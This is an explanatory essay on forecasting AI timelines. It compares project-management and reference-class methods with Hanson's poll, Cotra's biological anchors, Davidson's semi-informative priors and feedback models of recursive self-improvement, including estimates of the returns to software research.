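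Zhang and colleagues look for a threshold inside the AI. They build on von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. They suggest that the equivalent for AI is introspection, the ability to form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that current language models fully have this ability. Its absence may matter for an AI left to improve itself alone, but it seems less important at a company, where researchers can examine the model's workings themselves.

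In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress without changing R, because the work also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a system has crossed the boundary.

Slow progress is poor evidence that self-improvement hasn't become recursive. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor at a multiplication factor of 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the one before. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. A reactor gets through that many in minutes, but an AI company that needed six months per generation would take nearly 600 years.

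Burtsev also shows that a long cycle limits how much extra resources can speed up growth. If R stays at 1.1 and each cycle takes six months, compound growth cannot exceed about 21% a year, however much the company spends on research.

To show how much the strength of the feedback could matter, he simulated five cases that differ only in a. He set an upper limit on capability and placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level competence, halfway to it and superintelligence 80% of the way.

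| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence still arrives 22 years early. When a is 3, R rises slightly above 1 but falls below it again before AGI because the problems get harder, and even this brief period above 1 leaves a lasting lead.

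Burtsev set the 24 years to match surveys of experts and chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, so none of these dates is a forecast. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ for a real company. Existing tests measure how well AI does research tasks, but they don't isolate how much a better AI researcher speeds up the development of the next one.

The self-improving system can also be a group of companies. For example, each improvement at one of two laboratories might lead, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they are above it, because one improvement at each leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 at each in the next cycle.

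### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about takeoff in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Half of it was about whether the important loop runs inside one project or through the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected an AI in one place to go from modest ability to far beyond everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson summarised this position in a post of 19 November, *AI Go Foom*, and the word "foom" remained in use.

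In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky gave his main reason for doubting that self-improvement would be gradual. He argued that if a process that is good at developing other processes is used to improve itself, its progress should either level off or accelerate very rapidly ("FOOM"). Progress at anything like a human pace would require the returns on each improvement to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought extremely unlikely.

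Hanson replied that one kind of growth has opened up others before, but that the overall growth rate has very rarely changed. He asked readers what would persuade them that a company had even a tiny chance of success if it planned to keep its self-improving tools to itself until it could dominate most industries.

AI Impacts later made a similar case from the historical record. Positive feedback loops are common, but few come to dominate the world. Jumps worth more than about ten years of progress are rare, and the group had verified only about five. It called the question open and said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its mind. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also took a more quantitative approach, recasting the problem in terms of the returns on reinvesting intelligence in itself.

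Writers have also used "slow" to mean different things. AI Impacts records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses "slow" for something much quicker. It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at a more familiar 3% a year it takes 23 years.

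Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of transformative AI first, and expected it to change the world almost as much.

Yudkowsky disputed the last step in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that a precursor may contain nearly all the technology but have little of its effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced little power. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of much of the economy. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until a sufficiently powerful AI abruptly ended the world.

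He is right that a precursor's effects need not be proportional to its technology, and a similar problem affects Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest, and points out that the AI part could grow for a long time before it shows up in the total. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.5% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then goes from 100 to 105, 118, 171 and 424. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by only 77% over the four years before that. The takeoff fails the test for slowness even though the AI part grew at a constant percentage rate throughout.

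As of December 2026, AI progress has neither stalled nor exploded as AI has taken on more of the work of AI research, so a middle stage exists and can last for many months. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that people still direct the research and that nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself. The evidence so far favours Hanson's view that progress would be spread across many projects, though a single project could still pull away later. OpenAI and Anthropic both have AI systems doing substantial research, and Willison describes 2026 as the year when programming with AI agents took off at OpenAI, as it did for almost everyone else.

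Christiano's broad expectation that powerful AI would come before overwhelmingly powerful AI has also held up, though Yudkowsky never denied that there would be precursors. Their dispute about world output remains open, since output has not yet doubled within four years. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth for this stage, but such growth is also compatible with Christiano's view, as long as a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling.

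## How is an ordinary technology project forecast, and has AI been forecast that way?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how AI progress would unfold around the arrival of powerful AI. Other forecasters tried to predict when it would arrive, and several used much the same method as a bridge builder, estimating how much work was left and how quickly people were doing it.

### How a project manager arrives at a date

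A project manager starts with the scope, a description of what the team has to deliver. The manager breaks it into tasks, estimates how long each will take and notes which tasks have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the earliest date the project can finish.

Suppose a town orders a footbridge. Engineers need six months to design it. A crew can then lay the foundations in eight months while a workshop makes the 200 steel deck sections at 20 a month, which takes ten months. Assembly can start once both are finished and takes five months, and inspection takes one. The critical path runs through the steel, so the bridge can open after 6 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 22 months. The foundations could be two months late without delaying the opening.

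Once work is under way, the manager can replace the guessed rates with measured ones. If the workshop has made only 60 sections after four months, it is making 15 a month, and the remaining 140 will take another nine and a third months. The opening moves back by a little over three months, unless the town pays for a second workshop.

Estimates of this kind tend to be too low. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan something pay too little attention to how similar undertakings turned out. Psychologists call this underestimation the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked to think of comparable teams at the same stage. About 40%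 of those teams had given up, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert already knew these facts but had taken what Kahneman called the inside view, judging the project only by its own plan. The outside view starts from past cases. According to *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), it uses both their average outcome and the spread around it. Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results and estimates where the new project is most likely to fall in it.

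Flyvbjerg reports that transport projects exceeded their cost forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, after allowing for inflation. If the town's engineers say that the footbridge will cost £10 million, the average for bridges and tunnels suggests about £13.4 million. A town that wants to be fairly safe from an overrun needs the whole distribution of past overruns. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes the first practical use of the method, in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The method produced an estimate of £400 million, which included enough contingency to leave a 20% risk of an overrun.

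Flyvbjerg blames the overruns on both honest optimism and deliberate understatement of costs by people who want their project approved. He doubts that poor data explain the overruns, because errors from poor data would average out near zero and shrink as the data improved. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that overruns on computing projects follow a power law, with many small overruns and a few enormous ones. Managers who assume a bell curve therefore badly underestimate the risk of an enormous overrun. The paper proposes that this pattern arises because the components of a computer system depend on one another, so a problem in one can spread to others.

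Flyvbjerg acknowledges two limits to the outside view. A good reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology, and past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

### Five assumptions

The footbridge forecast works because five things are true, or nearly true:

1. The scope is fixed. The town wants the same bridge at the end as it did at the start.
2. The workforce comes from outside the project. The town decides how many people to hire, and a half-built bridge doesn't add to their number.
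3. There is a known scale for the remaining work. Anyone can count the steel sections still to be made.
4. Comparable past cases exist. Other towns have built bridges, and somebody recorded what they cost.
5. Work ends at completion. The crew goes home when the bridge opens.

Real projects break all of these assumptions. For example, clients change their minds and bridges need repairs. But clients changed their minds in earlier projects too, so the record of past overruns already includes some of the cost. The outside view can correct for a broken assumption as long as it broke in a similar way in the past.

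### Hanson's poll

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. The demonstration that impressed him most at a 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in words, and human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that his own area of AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and he kept asking experts he met for the same estimate until 2017.

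Dividing the 20 years by the share of the distance covered gives the total time needed. At 10% the total is 200 years, and at 5% it is 400. In his post, Hanson said only that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries. He later wrote of two to four centuries. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, some of which appear here with the totals they imply.

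| Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Total time implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 100 years |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 200 years |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 200 years |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 years |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 2,000 years |
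| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |

Hanson's estimate uses the footbridge calculation, with human-level ability as the scope and a constant rate of work. He tried to keep the scope fixed by asking about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. He called the result an outside view, but it differs from Kahneman's. The curriculum expert remembered teams that had finished or given up, whereas Hanson extrapolated from the early part of a single unfinished effort.

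The weakest part is the scale. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that meets many conditions at once, as when a school draws up a timetable. Faltings thought that programs had surpassed people at it decades before, while Rossi thought that the closely related field of constraint reasoning had covered only 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years. The gap between these estimates is so large that the two were probably measuring different things.

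AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same method to Hanson's survey and a larger one. Hanson's gives a median of 372 years from 2020, while the larger one, a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers with 107 usable answers, gives 36 years. Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield imply 24 years, while those from the eight with at least twenty years imply 142. One explanation is that most of the progress was recent, so newcomers had seen little except the fast part. Consistent with this, two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating.

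Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that experts asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years, which is hard to reconcile with progress of 5% in twenty years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to cover slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

Assuming a constant rate also gives poor forecasts for anything that grows by a percentage. Suppose an account starts with $1,000, grows by 10% a year, and has a target of $1 million. It reaches a tenth of the target after about 48 years. A forecast that assumes a constant rate would then predict 480 years in total, but the account reaches $1 million after about 72.

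Hanson's method could still work despite this objection if "distance" meant something that rises steadily while its inputs grow exponentially. But the computing power available to AI researchers had typically grown about a thousandfold every twenty years. If each twentieth of the distance requires another thousandfold increase, the remaining nineteen-twentieths require an increase of 10⁵⁷. Conventional computers could not provide that much computing power even with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth from the Sun, and evolution produced human brains with far less.

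By Hanson's arithmetic, the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 should have covered between 3.5% and 7% of the distance. In that time, AI has gone from describing videos badly to leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Some subfields, such as robotic grasping, may still have far to go, so the poll's dates could turn out right for them. But the poll has proved a poor forecast for AI as a whole. Hanson was slow to abandon the forecast, and according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought AI was probably at least a century away.

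### Cotra's estimate of the compute needed

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated compute as the key bottleneck, so she could measure the remaining distance in computing operations instead of as a share of the whole. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

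Her calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra's main estimates start from the brain, which she put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and then ask how much training a model of similar size would need. Others start from the computation in one human childhood and youth, or in all of evolution. She weighted these "anchors" by how plausible she found them.
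2. Project how much compute the largest training run will be able to use each year. This depends on the price of chips, on how much a company or government will spend, and on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute required.
3. Find the year in which the available compute reaches the requirement.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her model gave a probability of about 46% that the compute would be attainable by 2050. Her overall median forecast was 2050.

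Cotra's forecast is closer to the footbridge forecast than Hanson's poll is. It has a target and a scale, and its growth rates are trend lines that AI itself does not affect. Cotra had no earlier transformative technologies of the same kind to compare with, so she used brains instead. The calculation does not cover what happens after the target date.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's projections with what happened. She had been close on spending and the price of chips, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Overall, she expected the effective compute available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

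Alexander puts the gap at about twelve powers of ten. Closing it would take nearly 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold growth a year, or less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, that gives dates of about 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow.

The mistake began with a single study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years because she expected progress towards transformative AI to be slower than progress on a narrow test with a clear score. It was faster. Alexander argues that the image test was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings on it, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms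 than on any other main part of the model.

So the biggest error had little to do with feedback. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that recursive self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. The error was the same kind a manager would make by misjudging the speed of a steel workshop. Feedback still matters, though. When Davidson added it to Cotra's framework in 2023, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043. With corrected growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030.

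By then, Cotra had already brought her median forecast forward to 2040 in her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. One reason was that her trend lines had left out the possibility of AI automating parts of AI research. Another was an accounting error. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed, a difference equal to about eight years of the fall in chip prices she expected.

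She also changed the target. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the AI could then speed up the rest. The scope was therefore less fixed than the method requires.

Alexander thinks the method was sound and one bad number ruined it. He thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving an average near the most plausible one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating the compute required, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Neither side can prove its case yet, because nobody will know the true requirement until someone has met it. By contrast, the footbridge's manager knew on the first day that there were 200 sections. A median of 2050 looks much too late as of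 December 2026.

### Davidson's count of failures

Two years before he worked on Cotra's model, Davidson tried a method that didn't require estimating how much work was left. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

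Laplace's rule of succession is an old answer to questions of this kind. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next attempt. Davidson counted 64 years without AGI up to 2020, so the chance would be 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% over 16 years. But the rule also gives the absurd result that, in 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year.

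Davidson therefore replaced the even chance with a much lower one, based on reference classes. He estimated a first-year chance of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50 from ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and of less than 1 in 130 from technologies that transformed work and society. Notable mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170, though he considered them the least informative class. A fourth class, high-impact technologies that people were trying to build in 2020, gave only a rough upper limit.

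Davidson settled on about 1 in 300 for the chance of AGI in the first year of research. In his formula, 64 years without AGI reduce the annual chance to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%. Counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years raised the 16-year figure to 8%, and counting increases in compute raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. After weighting these versions, and giving some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

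He dropped the assumption that anyone can measure the remaining work, and relied heavily on comparable past cases. He still kept the target fixed and took the amount of effort as given. He thought other people using the same framework would get different results because his classes of past cases were loosely defined.

The calculation cannot account for AI's progress since 2020. Assuming that nothing meets Davidson's definition of AGI by the end of 2026, the simplest version counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, and the chance for the next year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress at all. Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point to be adjusted in light of other evidence, and by December 2026 that evidence matters far more than the starting point. The arrival of AGI by 2036 would not refute him, because he gave it an 8%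 chance.

### A Manhattan Project away

In the remaining attempt, *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) considered whether the project model applied to AI yet. They pointed out that in 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and the government could put thousands of people to work on them at once.

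Levin and Maas call this divisibility a problem's "surface area". When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having ideas in the right order, and extra money does little to speed it up. When it is large enough that a huge effort could solve the problem within several years, the field is on what they call the "runway". They based the size of such an effort on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. The same share of GDP in 2020 was about $80 billion a year.

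They gave no date. They listed six signs that AGI was approaching the runway:

- researchers have a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI
- they know how results depend on data, compute and other inputs
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- teams can try several approaches at once
- experiments give quick results
- companies and governments behave as if they had seen a way forward

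Levin and Maas thought it most likely that the runway existed but that AI had not reached it. No leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan, and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They also thought it possible that enlarging existing systems would be enough, in which case AI was already on the runway, or that a single unexpected discovery would produce AGI without a runway.

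In effect, they treated a fixed scope and a measure of the remaining work as things that research must achieve before anyone can plan a project. They compared such a project to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, with a government supplying the workforce. They also noted that AGI might quickly improve itself into something far more capable, so they did not assume that work would end when the project was complete.

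Several of the six signs have since appeared. Alexander reports that the relationship between compute and results has mostly held, and that much of the improvement since 2020 has come from building giant data centres. This makes it more plausible than it seemed in 2020 that AI was already on the runway. Levin and Maas expected that only a few wealthy states could afford a sprint, but private companies have led this one. Spending is an imperfect sign, however, because companies also build data centres to serve existing customers.

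No laboratory has yet published a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Levin and Maas did not include AI's own contribution to the research among their signs, and they discussed self-improvement only as something that might follow AGI.

### What the project view gets right

A task list makes it hard to forget the slow steps. If the footbridge's engineers worked ten times as fast, the design would take 0.6 months instead of six, but the bridge would still take more than 16 months. Similarly, faster programmers at an AI company do not shorten a training run. Anyone who forecasts AI from a single rising curve can easily miss these slow steps.

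Separate cost estimates are also easier to check and correct than a single predicted date such as 2050. Cotra wrote down a figure for each part of her model, so critics could find the faulty one. Her estimates for spending and chip prices, the items most like those in a construction budget, were the most accurate.

The record of overruns is a good reason to distrust confident schedules from people who need funding. Levin and Maas describe an example from AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, pursuing what people would now call AGI with only a primitive idea of what that would involve. Those who regard AI as a normal technology can fairly ask why today's promises should be more reliable. But overruns don't justify lengthening every forecast by a third. Hanson and Cotra were not promoting a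 project, and both expected progress to be slower than it was.

Large parts of AI development are ordinary projects. A data centre has a planned capacity, a hired workforce and an opening date, and its builders can consult the costs of earlier ones. Once it opens, it is harder to assume that hired people do all the work, because the models that run in it now do some of the research on their successors.

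## What changes when the product joins the workforce?

The town that ordered the footbridge decides how many people will build it. An AI company also decides how many researchers to hire and how many chips to buy, but how much research it gets from those chips depends partly on how good its AI is. If its staff find a way to run a model on half the compute, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

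*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such a workforce could become. AI models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a person's working day. At 500,000 tokens per working day, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

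The estimate of 20 million artificial researchers at OpenAI is hypothetical. It assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than current systems, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. For forecasting, the growth of the AI workforce matters more than its size. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and better software is responsible for a substantial part of that. Chan and colleagues expect that if AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

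The assumption that the workforce comes from outside is therefore only partly true for AI. Managers still choose how many chips to buy and how many to divert from paying customers to research, but the research itself determines how much labour each chip supplies.

### The feedback model

The simplest equation with this property is

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is the level of AI capability or efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the initial speed, and the exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on the current level.

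An exponent of 0 gives the project model's constant rate of work, an exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and anything above 1 gives a vertical asymptote. Between 0 and 1, the feedback is weak. Doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A grows by more each year but its percentage growth rate falls.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so every version begins at the same speed. The table gives the time each version takes to reach 8, and then to go from 8 to 64.

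| Exponent p | Years from 1 to 8 | Further years from 8 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Both stages are eightfold increases, or three doublings, so they take equally long with exponential growth. At p = 1.5 the first three doublings take 1.17, 0.83 and 0.59 years, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before. The curve is A = 16/(4 − t)², with its asymptote at year 4.

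The completion date of a project depends heavily on where the goal is set, but under strong feedback it hardly depends on the goal at all. If two forecasters disagree only about the goal, which one puts at 8 and the other at 64, their dates are 112 years apart at p = 0 and 11 months apart at p = 1.5. Also at p = 1.5, a third forecaster who set the goal at one million would give a date about a day and a half before year 4.

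This would make some familiar arguments less important. Scott Alexander and his critics disagree about whether Cotra could have estimated the compute that transformative AI requires. With strong feedback, a large error in that estimate would shift the date only slightly, provided AI was already doing the research before it reached the requirement. But errors in k and p would matter a great deal. If p is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the asymptote moves from year 4 to year 20, and going from 8 to 64 takes about three years, which is not very different from exponential growth.

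### Solomonoff's computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put this loop into equations using the price of computing, which then halved about every four years. He assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the profession would have doubled and the price would halve every two years. As computing became cheaper, people could buy more artificial scientists, who would make it cheaper still.

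His model has two equations. In the first, the computer science community grows at a speed equal to annual spending on AI computers multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Under these equations, the community becomes infinitely large in a finite time at any level of spending above zero.

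Solomonoff calculated how long the community would take to become infinite at three levels of spending. If a year's budget, at starting prices, could buy artificial scientists equal to the whole human profession, it would take 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, whereas a bridge built by a hundredth of the crew would take about 100 times as long.

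He also guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would reduce this to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. These estimates assumed that somebody had worked out how to make a machine solve problems as people do. He thought this required a general theory, which he estimated would take 1 to 50 years to develop.

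Solomonoff predicted that the number of computer scientists would grow by a factor of at least 100 over those 11 years, rather than become infinite. He suggested that a scientific community 100 times larger might give humanity a century's worth of inventions in one year.

Ord's simpler version of the case starts once AI can supply all the labour. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the AI researchers run on the new chips and work twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so the total time approaches four years but never exceeds it.

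This is the feedback model with p = 2. Its growth is explosive because it assumes that twice as much research labour always gets twice as much done, and that each doubling is no harder to achieve than the last. Neither has been true of Moore's law, which, as Ord points out, has required more and more labour and capital to sustain.

### What determines the exponent

The economist Charles Jones had included both problems in an equation for technological progress in 1995:

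dA/dt = δLᵃA¹⁻ᵇ

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two numbers describe what slows research down:

- **a measures duplicated effort.** If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is 0.5, because they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, they make it only about 41% faster.
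- **b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.** If b is 0.5, a team of constant size will see its percentage growth rate halve by the time technology has improved fourfold.

(This a has nothing to do with the a in Burtsev's model, which measured the strength of feedback.)

Jones was writing about whole economies. With a constant number of researchers, his equation gives growth slower than exponential, because the exponent on A is less than 1. He suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, so more people were having ideas. The economist Michael Kremer had found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, and he modelled this as growth towards a vertical asymptote. In both accounts the feedback depends on human births, so each cycle takes decades.

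An AI company can make new researchers by copying files. Let C be the compute that runs them, and let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute supplies. If AI does all the research, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)ᵃA¹⁻ᵇ = δCᵃA¹⁺ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If the company buys no more chips, C is fixed, so δCᵃ is a constant and replaces k. The equation is then the feedback model, with p = 1 + a − b. Improving efficiency enlarges the workforce, which accounts for the +a in the exponent, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which accounts for the −b. Progress accelerates if a is larger than b.

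Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same substitution and notes that a growing stock of chips could speed up progress further. The equation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes a heated debate about whether this need for compute could stop the loop. The equation also treats progress as continuous, although new models arrive months apart.

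The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, here called p. Most other writers, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, use it for a/b, the returns to research. This is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If a/b is 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and the same chips then supply twice as much labour, which is just enough to keep growth at the same percentage rate. Both a/b and Ord's exponent, 1 + a − b, are above 1 when a is larger than b, so the two versions of r cross the threshold at the same point.

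Away from the threshold, r and p can differ widely. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, r is 3 but p is only 1.2, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, r is again 3, but p is 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the last. The returns to research, r, therefore determine whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply.

Below the threshold, the project view still works even when AI does all the research. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the company's stock of chips doubles every year. Efficiency will settle into doubling four times a year. Research effort then doubles five times a year, once from new chips and four times from better software, and 0.8 × 5 = 4. Progress would be very fast but steady, and its pace would depend on how quickly the company bought chips. A forecaster could measure the new rate and extend it to get a sensible date.

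### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) gives the newest estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. He pools this with three estimates of gains in training efficiency and finds that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year. Research staff at leading AI laboratories have doubled about 1.24 times a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07.

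Eth and Davidson had made the best-known estimate a year earlier, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how quickly software efficiency had doubled in particular domains with how quickly research input had grown, using the cost of training AI rather than the cost of running it. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4, with no central figure. If r is within that range, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would not slow fully automated research.

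Other estimates give less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's comparison includes a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues, based on chess programs, with a central value below 1. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relied on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

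| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Doubling times in particular domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
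| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the majority could be wrong. Two of the estimates come from the same branch of AI, and several share a method, so they may share its mistakes. Most of the ranges also extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that runs away.

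Better statistics would not fix this, because the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill had no direct measure of research labour, so they counted the people who had published papers in each field. A count that is too narrow misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, and one that is too broad includes people who contributed nothing. Chan and colleagues list several other problems, which don't all push in the same direction:

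- Compute grew quickly during the years that the data cover, and some software ideas pay off mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps a lot with a large amount of compute and relatively little with a small amount. Estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that really came from more chips, which would make r too high.
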